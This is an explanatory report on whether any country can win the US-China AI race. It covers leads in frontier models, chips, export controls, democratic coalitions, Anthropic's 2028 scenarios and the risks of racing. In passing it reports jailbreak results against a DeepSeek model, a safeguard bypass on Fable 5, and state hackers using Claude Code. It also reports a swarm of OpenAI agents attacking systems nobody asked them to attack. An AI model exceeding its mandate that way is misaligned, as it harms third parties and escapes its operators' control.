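# Can one country win the AI race? National leads, bargaining power and multilateral governance

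## What winning an AI race would mean

The "AI race" is the competition among countries, chiefly the United States and China, to lead in artificial intelligence. Politicians and company heads use "winning" to mean at least four things: building the most capable AI first, putting AI to work fastest at home, supplying it to everyone else, or gaining so much power from it that no rival can resist. A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another, as the United States is at the end of 2026.

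### The technology and who leads in it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A country's AI lead is the time by which its best systems are ahead of another country's, which analysts usually give in months.

Several of the companies that build frontier models are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could match the ablest people at most mental tasks. The step after that is superintelligence (ASI), which would be far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that ASI could be as far beyond us as we are beyond frogs. The paper also explains why this step might come quickly. AI systems already do a good part of the engineering behind new AI systems. If better AI speeds up that work, and the work then produces still better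 AI, progress could accelerate in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. This possibility is the main reason anyone thinks a lead of a few months could matter for decades.

Building and running AI models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculations they perform. The American firm Nvidia designs the leading chips, but no country makes them alone. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study of the whole supply chain, American dominance in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe.

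Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or AI models abroad. The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In 2026, export controls also forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch, when someone found a way around the model's safeguards.

A laboratory short of compute can save some by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented large distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic attributes the ones it found to Chinese laboratories. The China specialist Kyle Chan discussed these campaigns before a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) calls them serious but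 doubts that they fully explain China's progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish original research that American researchers take seriously.

Most of the top Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. A user can adapt such a model, keep private data in-house and continue using the model whatever its maker or any government later decides. Most of the top American models are closed, so customers pay to use them over the internet.

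As of December 2026 the United States leads in frontier models, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in front. Their main Chinese pursuers are DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, and Zhipu. In November the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months and American compute at about seven times China's. Much of the difference in compute comes from spending. Chan reported in April that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. But by Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200.

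### Four meanings of winning

The simplest way to win is to build the most capable model first. The United States is winning in this sense, but its lead lasts only until somebody releases a better model. *Beyond the Space Race*, a 2025 essay by Scott, a former US diplomat, contrasts this with the space race, in which everyone could see and date milestones such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon. AI improves continuously, and it would be hard to say even who reached AGI first, because researchers have no agreed definition of AGI.

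Being first also does not guarantee customers. Kennedy (2026) argues in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* that the United States could build the world's most advanced AI and still lose the global market. This has happened in part on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, where Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads.

Winning can also mean spreading AI fastest through one's own economy. On this view, a model's value depends on how factories, hospitals and offices use it. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about this than about AGI. The State Council's "AI+" initiative, set out in August 2025, aims for more than 70% penetration of AI agents, applications and devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and difficult to quantify, so they are better evidence of Beijing's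 goals than of future adoption. Public opinion may help adoption. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

Robotics shows how a country could win on adoption while losing on capability. Chan thinks American firms have the best AI models for controlling robots but may struggle to manufacture robots on China's scale. The Chinese company Unitree announced that it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If that pattern holds, China could fill its factories with AI-driven machines while American firms still had the best robot software.

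A third kind of winner supplies the rest of the world with AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* counts over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and more than 180,000 models that developers have built from them. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Downloads overstate use, though, because they are free and a downloaded model may never be used. American companies are far ahead in revenue, and Rhodium Group finds that businesses split their work, sending routine tasks to cheap open-weight models and the hardest ones to American frontier models.

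*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, treats the competition as two separate games. In the first, the United States and China compete for first place. In the second, every other country can get AI that is good enough without building a frontier model, but has to choose whom to depend on, and how. For most governments, the second game is the only one that affects them directly.

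A country that supplies the world gains influence but also depends on its customers. Rhodium Group argues that China's advantages in connected devices and industrial AI hold only while foreign markets stay open to it. If the rich democracies agreed on network standards that excluded Chinese equipment, China's factories would have too few buyers. A country could therefore win the export contest and still be unable to dictate terms to its customers.

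The last and most ambitious meaning is a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a situation in which AI allows the leader to hold and consolidate its position indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and that the military edge would overcome even nuclear deterrents.

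Whether a small lead could give a country a decisive advantage depends partly on how AI capabilities grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe AI development as a series of capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to expect that at some level, AI will give its owner a decisive advantage even over a rival just one level below. If progress is smoother, the leader would have to be several levels ahead to gain that advantage.

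The first country to develop a technology may not dominate it, and the usual example is the atomic bomb. The United States built the first one in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that Chinese laboratories would probably develop superintelligence soon after American ones, unless being first gave an immediate and decisive advantage.

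Only the fourth meaning, decisive advantage, gives the race an end. Under the other three, some country is always ahead, the order can change from year to year, and coming second is a familiar commercial or military disadvantage. People who disagree about whether one country can win are mostly disagreeing about decisive advantage, even when they cite model rankings or market share.

### How the race became official language

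American officials thought in terms of a lead before they talked much about winning. When the Biden administration introduced its chip controls in 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States had to "maintain as large a lead as possible", a goal with no end point.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, set artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the race's finishing line. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data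 centre companies, and money to pay for them. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", which requires suppliers to fill a project's orders ahead of others.

All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most writers would call that superintelligence, so the Commission was proposing a race to something well beyond AGI as usually defined. The proposal was advisory, and the Commission did not specify what the country would do with the lead after gaining it.

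The Trump administration adopted the language of racing in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). In the foreword, President Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's official summary lists three goals: having the most powerful AI systems in the world, leading in their application, because growth and jobs come from using them, and getting other countries to adopt American systems, hardware and standards. These goals match the first three meanings of winning, in order, and the foreword's "dominance" is closest to the fourth.

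On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, reporters in Ireland asked President Trump about it. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails" but said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would itself help with the dangers. Whoever wins AI wins only if the first kind of victory brings the others with it, and the download figures and the history of the bomb both give reason to doubt that.

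Nine days later, at the UN General Assembly, Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were heading to the UN to ask for such oversight, days before Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping.

In that speech, Trump used "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). His promise that the United States would win superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*) is therefore weak evidence that the US government has set out to build superintelligence in the technical sense.

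Chinese policy sounds different. Chan describes China as running several AI races at once, in efficiency, adoption and physical machines, and compares only its drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI. Zhipu's founder repeated the company's commitment to that goal to employees in July 2026.

### Ways of agreeing, and four positions

Governments that want to limit or share AI can do so in three settings. Multilateral governance is open to all or most states, as with the UN's Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Bilateral governance is between two states, as when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Club governance is among a chosen group, such as the coalition of rich democracies that Rhodium Group wants to set standards for trusted technology. Writers often use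 "multilateral" loosely to include clubs. Just Security's *Trump's Balancing Act with China on Frontier AI Policy* applies the word to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7 group of wealthy democracies and which the first Trump administration joined largely to counter China.

New coalitions, existing UN forums and direct US-China efforts can work side by side. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Patricia Kim recommends using all three to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

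There are broadly four positions on the AI race. Some people believe that one country, or an alliance around it, can gain a decisive advantage and should try to. Others think no country can win alone, because rivals will copy or sabotage the leader's work or withhold something the leader needs. A third group sees an AI lead as a bargaining chip that a state can offer to give up, share or limit in return for a concession. A fourth group wants all or most states to set the rules for AI together through global forums, whoever is ahead.

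## The case that one country or alliance can and should win

People who want the United States and its allies to win the AI race argue that AI will change the military balance, that someone will build it whatever any single country decides, that the world would be worse off with an authoritarian state in the lead, and that democracies control most of the world's advanced compute. If all four claims are true, a democracy that holds back lets an authoritarian state take the lead and is no safer as a result.

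### How an AI lead could become military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 book-length online essay *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. The country could put the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, all smarter than the best human ones, to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories to mass-produce the new weapons.

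Aschenbrenner compares what follows to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with weapons about 20 to 30 years ahead, beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI compresses a century of progress into ten years, a two-year lead equals about 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the Gulf War gap. A two-month lead equals less than two years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner considers it plausible that a lead of only months would be decisive. For that to happen, progress would have to be even faster, or the first superintelligences would have to be able to cripple an enemy's forces directly, for instance by hacking them.

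The argument is weaker where it depends on factories. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that however well a model scores on a test, someone still has to find the minerals for a drone, build the factory and train the unit that flies it. Some supporters of an American lead share this worry. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity over 200 times as large. Chhabra concluded that China might be far better placed to turn powerful AI into military strength.

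A small lead in AI could matter first in hacking, because hacking needs no factories. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them into an attack. Anthropic released it to selected partners in April. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

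But leading in AI does not stop rivals from using the leader's models. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic caught hackers backed by the Chinese state using Claude Code, its programming tool, to target about 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

### Why a country might not want to stop alone

Opponents of AI safety laws often argue that if the United States slows down, China will jump ahead. In early 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that this was "absolutely correct".

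His reason was that no one can pass a law that binds both the United States and China. Within the United States, Congress can pass a law that applies to every AI company, so a careful company need not lose out to a careless one. Amodei called the situation between the two countries "Hobbesian international anarchy", after Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher who thought that people without a common ruler must live in fear of one another.

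Many people who disagree about the rest of the case accept that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Bauschard agrees, though he finds most of Amodei's argument about China more asserted than demonstrated. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) used the same argument against him.

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement by both countries to stop would fail in a close race. He contrasts it with the nuclear arms treaties of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. With AI, he argues, a government that cheated for a few months might gain a decisive advantage, and each side would fear that the other was already cheating.

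This argument depends on the claim that a lead of a few months is enough for a country to dominate its rivals. If a country needs a lead of several years, it gains much less by cheating on a treaty for a few months, and the treaty is easier to keep.

Amodei was less dismissive of treaties than Aschenbrenner was. He told ChinaTalk that treaties might make things 10% safer and that "we should absolutely seize that 10%". He also thought that really compelling evidence of danger could change both governments' minds, and that people who wanted a pause should look for that evidence first.

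### Why it would matter who leads

Past dictatorships all ended eventually, partly because dictators depend on soldiers who can refuse orders and generals who can stage coups. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would end this dependence, because a robot army and police force could be perfectly obedient to one leader while AI systems monitored every citizen for dissent. He prefers free societies because they can find and correct their mistakes. His argument doesn't depend on having better values than the CCP, and he says he doesn't know what the right values are.

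Anthropic makes a similar argument from what China already does, such as using facial recognition and biometric data to control people in Xinjiang. Others expect the leader to write the rules for everyone else. Frederick Kempe, who heads the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy think tank, notes that the internet's designers built it to favour openness and free speech, which shaped two generations of life online. In the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, he sees AI as a second such opportunity and fears that if the democracies lose it, AI will serve political control.

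Anthropic also thinks Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence of how weak Chinese companies' safeguards were in 2025, but weaker evidence of how the Chinese government would treat a superintelligence, which would threaten the government's own rule if it escaped control.

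Obedient robot armies are a danger in democracies too. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants to ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use in the United States and to give courts or a review panel a possible "off switch" for those the military uses abroad. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to any government or company. If he is right, an American victory protects freedom only if American institutions survive it.

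A participant in the online debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that people rarely get to choose between a world led by America and one led by China. More often, they can affect whether China gets AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after. On this view, a typical export control extends the American lead by a few months, and its supporters need to show what benefit those extra months would bring.

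### Control of compute

Supporters of an American lead think compute gives the United States a way to win, because the country and its allies control the supply of the best chips. China has talented researchers, plentiful data and cheap energy, but Anthropic thinks these are of little use without enough chips.

Compute also helps a laboratory find better methods, because researchers test ideas by running experiments and more chips allow more experiments. As AI models take over more of the research, more chips also let the laboratory run more of those models. Anthropic therefore expects a compute lead to compound into a lead in algorithms and then into a durable AI lead.

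Chhabra told the Senate that chipmaking tools are the strongest form of leverage. Smugglers can bring in finished chips, and companies can stockpile them before a ban. A complete set of chipmaking tools would let China make its own chips for years, but building one from scratch is exceptionally hard.

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind by evading American export controls. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The laboratories make up for some of the remaining chip shortage by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Anthropic treats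 these as loopholes that governments can close.

Aschenbrenner was much less confident that a shortage of chips would hold China back. In 2024 he thought China could make adequate AI chips with older technology, build power plants faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacked. He considered theft so easy that his most urgent recommendation was to lock down the American laboratories. Because he and Anthropic disagree on this, he focuses on guarding secrets, while Anthropic focuses on guarding the supply chain.

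### A coalition of democracies

Few people who support winning the AI race think the United States should try to win it alone. In 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition to lead in AI. He and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called this strategy the "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

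Amodei added detail to the proposal in June 2026. Members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, so that a company could test a model to one set of standards. They might also approve AI-designed medicines jointly. Members would defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, and would have to renounce AI-powered repression at home.

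The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries prepared to meet its standards. Each member would remain sovereign. Amodei wants to make membership so attractive, and exclusion so disadvantageous, that ideally the whole world would join.

Aschenbrenner also imagines a settlement, but only after the United States is certain to win. The United States would then offer its rivals a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on dangerous AI. In Amodei's version, other countries can join before anyone has won, and the offer improves as the coalition grows.

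### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic turned this thinking into a forecast in May 2026. *2028* describes one world in which American policymakers act on chips, distillation and exports, and another in which they don't.

In the first scenario, the United States and its allies close the loopholes. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. Most of the world uses American AI, which makes the alliance more attractive to join and gives it more influence over the rules.

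In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough. American companies invented the technology, but the democracies get no security advantage from it.

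Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. Three (model intelligence, domestic adoption and global distribution) match the first three meanings of winning. The fourth is resilience, meaning which countries stay politically stable as AI changes their economies.

Anthropic considers model intelligence most important because better models help win customers at home and abroad. But it accepts that a country with slightly less intelligent models could end up ahead by using AI better, which is roughly what happens in the second scenario.

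Anthropic expects a continuing contest in which the leader has to keep defending its position, and says the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line. This is a more modest claim than Aschenbrenner's. It is also in some tension with Anthropic's hope that the democracies can "lock in" a lead of one to two years, since locking in a lead implies that it no longer needs constant defence.

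Anthropic's choice of scenarios favors tighter controls. In one scenario, governments tighten controls and the lead grows. In the other, they do not and it shrinks. Anthropic leaves out the outcome that critics of export controls expect, in which governments tighten controls and China catches up anyway. The lead of 12 to 24 months is also a target, and it is well above Dan Wang's estimate of the present lead.

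Political will may be harder to secure than chips. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts have turned out, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He expected governments to tighten security as AI grew more powerful, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed instead.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

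Amodei and Aschenbrenner argue that racing to build AI is dangerous when the race is close, and that a country well ahead would have time to be careful. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.

Aschenbrenner thinks the leader might have to give up part of its lead during an intelligence explosion, either by waiting six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. If the United States led by only two months, he expects that it would do neither, for fear of China. Anthropic adds that companies in a close race would rush out products with less testing, and that governments would be reluctant to regulate them.

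A country can widen its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival. Going faster uses up the time it wanted to spend on safety, which is why Amodei favours export controls. In theory, they widen the lead without making either country go faster.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to use some of the lead to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI was now speeding up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face. He proposed first putting independent evaluators inside each AI company, then agreeing on standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

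According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. He hopes that slowing down will allow "even an extra year or two" for safety work, but Wang estimates the US lead at six to nine months. If Wang is right, the United States cannot get the time Amodei wants under his rule unless its lead grows or China slows down too.

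Slowing down together would require China's trust, which the measures meant to widen the lead do not help build. Amodei's essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts he will eventually need China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

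A national lead also does nothing about the race between American companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which each laboratory has reason to keep going whatever the others do, even if all would prefer to slow down. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI could not relax if Anthropic were two weeks behind. Amodei's plan for coordination among companies is meant to address this, though he says parts of it face legal obstacles and need government support.

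A lead also lasts only until the rival catches up. If Chinese laboratories are as careless as Anthropic thinks, a longer lead would delay their dangerous system but not prevent it. The leader would have to use that time to share safety methods, build defences or force others to accept limits. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. Amodei has said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

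In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### The people making the case profit from it

Anthropic sells AI, and the policies it recommends would hurt its Chinese competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said in the Chinese press that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Lawfare reported that when he published his essay, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis.

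Anthropic replies that it has given up money for its principles. In September 2025 it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, a decision Chhabra described as putting national security ahead of near-term profit. He also asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would stop competitors from taking the customers Anthropic had turned away. Amodei says the company has often sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead.

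A better reply is that people with no AI model to sell hold the same view. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, while warning that superintelligence would endanger the winner too. The Atlantic Council also wants American and allied leadership, though its commission on AI includes industry executives. Commercial interest can also lead companies to oppose restrictions on chip sales. Nvidia, which is far larger than Anthropic, wants to sell more chips to China and argues that restrictions send customers to Huawei.

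Anthropic's financial interest in the argument is a reason to want outside evidence for the parts that the company is best placed to know about, such as how much Chinese laboratories gain from distilling its models, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### An alliance is not a lone country

The United States cannot by itself deny compute to China, because essential parts of the chip supply chain are in other countries. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American firms design. Japanese and South Korean companies supply other essential parts of the chain.

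Supporters can fairly reply that they never claimed that America could win alone. Anthropic names the allied companies and credits them with the lead, and Amodei's coalition is meant to keep them together. But an American win then depends on the allies continuing to agree, and they have not always agreed quickly. Chhabra told the Senate that the Biden administration's efforts with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were too slow to stop China from stockpiling equipment.

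Taiwan is the most exposed member of any such alliance, because China claims it as its territory. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that some forecasts for AGI and some for China's readiness to invade Taiwan gave the same year, 2027. He compared Taiwan's position to that of Berlin in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had been under the city.

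## The case that no country can win alone

People who say that no country can win the AI race alone can mean three things. Some, mainly people who study supply chains, mean that no country can build frontier AI without foreign suppliers. Others, including some economists, mean that no country can stay ahead for long, because its rivals copy it. Researchers who study war and AI safety make the most radical claim, that a country could finish first and still be worse off than if nobody had raced.

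A person can hold one of these views and reject another. The Austrian institute oiip thinks that almost no state can control every layer of AI production, and that open models catch up with the best ones within months. Yet it treats the contest between the United States and China as a race that the first to finish wins.

### What each country has to get from abroad

Most countries have no prospect of building frontier AI alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities by itself. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) calls self-sufficiency a "strategic dead end" for such countries. It is harder to show that the United States and China cannot succeed alone.

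American firms design the best AI chips. Rhodium Group reports that only the United States and its partners supply the specialised software these firms use. China also has capable designers, such as Huawei with its Ascend chips, but China's main difficulty is manufacturing the chips they design.

Chip factories use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from ASML's machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The United States has no EUV maker of its own, and China cannot buy the machines.

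China is trying to build them instead. By August 2026 its EUV prototype had made no chips, James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October Chinese sources advertised a breakthrough, but Jo (2026) doubted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that it brought China close to ASML. China has got further with immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. It has started producing its own, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, though James put the planned output at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. Based on ASML's history, Low and colleagues expect China to make DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s.

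The United States relies on Taiwan for chip fabrication. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. By Rhodium Group's count, the Taiwanese company TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity below 7 nanometres as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have at 7. TSMC is moving most of that capacity to 2 nanometres. To protect supplies like these, the United States leads a coalition under the Pax Silica Declaration of January 2026. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* lists Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and India among the declaration's signatories. Taiwan supported the declaration but is not on the list.

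An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it running. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of the market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. American export controls ban sales of this memory to China, and the Chinese company CXMT hasn't yet shown that it can mass-produce its own. Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processors for 1.2 million to 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. For comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025. But China can't finish the Ascend chips without high-bandwidth memory.

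The American alliance, in turn, depends on China for minerals. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 critical materials. It produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cables that AI data centres use in huge quantities. It also refines nearly all the dysprosium and terbium, two rare earths used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, robots and the chipmaking machines that the alliance refuses to sell to China.

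In October 2025 China announced that companies anywhere in the world would need its permission to trade products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium. It then suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with the United States. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported that a similar suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony runs until 27 January 2027, but that China still bans sales to American military users. Opening a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average, so even a united alliance of democracies would have to rely on Chinese materials for most of the race.

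Talent is harder to assign to a country, because researchers can move. BCG (2026) credits the American lead partly to talent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China trails in talent because it trails in compute. A laboratory with few chips has fewer chances to develop its own researchers, and researchers prefer to work where chips are plentiful.

Neither country makes everything that frontier AI needs, though China may eventually do so. Rhodium Group calls it the only nation with a credible path to becoming highly self-sufficient across the whole supply chain. Foreign companies still sell about three quarters of the chipmaking tools that Chinese factories buy. But since mid-2024, the five largest Chinese toolmakers have grown their sales by 36% a year, while sales in China by the five largest foreign toolmakers have fallen by 3% a year.

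Cutting off supplies also works slowly. If China stopped selling germanium, American companies would build new data centres more slowly, but the existing ones would keep running. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to stop servicing restricted machines in Chinese chip factories, but without servicing those machines would wear out only gradually. A supplier can hold a country back this way over several years, but it could do much less to slow a country during an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months.

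### A lead that others can copy

The economist Jason Furman thinks the AI race has no finish line. In an interview with Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, he said Americans have to accept that China will learn from and copy their discoveries, and that they will copy China's in turn.

Furman also expects fewer and fewer customers to care which laboratory is ahead. He compares frontier laboratories to a carmaker that raises the top speed of its cars from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about the difference, but a car that does 100 is fast enough for everyone else. Customers can also switch easily from one AI model to another, whereas people who wanted to leave Facebook had to leave their friends behind.

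He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not work. The exception is large because hacking is also where a small AI lead could first become military power.

Babic and Wong, two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026) that "AI race" is a misnomer. Competitors in a race want something that only one of them can have, but anyone can run DeepSeek's models without taking them away from anybody else. They are right about AI as a product. Their argument is weaker for military power, because two rivals cannot both dominate each other.

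The political scientist Ian Bremmer focuses more on how copying affects safety. Startups already use Chinese models because they are cheap, so rules that bind only American companies leave out much of the world's AI. In a video for GZERO Media, he argues that no country or company can manage the risks of AI alone.

None of this would persuade Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. If he is right, it hardly matters that rivals would have caught up a year later, so a critic has to show that winning would itself turn out badly.

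### Granting the racers their assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if two assumptions behind the case for racing are true. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions for the sake of argument, without needing to believe either.

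The claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage rests on strong assumptions. Superintelligence would have to make its owner stronger very suddenly, because gradual growth would give rivals time to build their own or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Otherwise a losing rival could still threaten to destroy American cities.

This is why Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI. AGI might spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, and leave rival armies roughly equal.

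They derive three barriers to victory from the two assumptions. A country would have to avoid war with a threatened rival, keep control of the system it built, and then stop the people in charge of that system from taking over at home.

### A rival with a reason to attack

The United States and China avoid war partly because either could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. If superintelligence could take that ability away, a rational Chinese government would see an American project to build it as a threat to China's survival and would have to act before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think China might risk attacking data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, if it judged that the war could stay limited.

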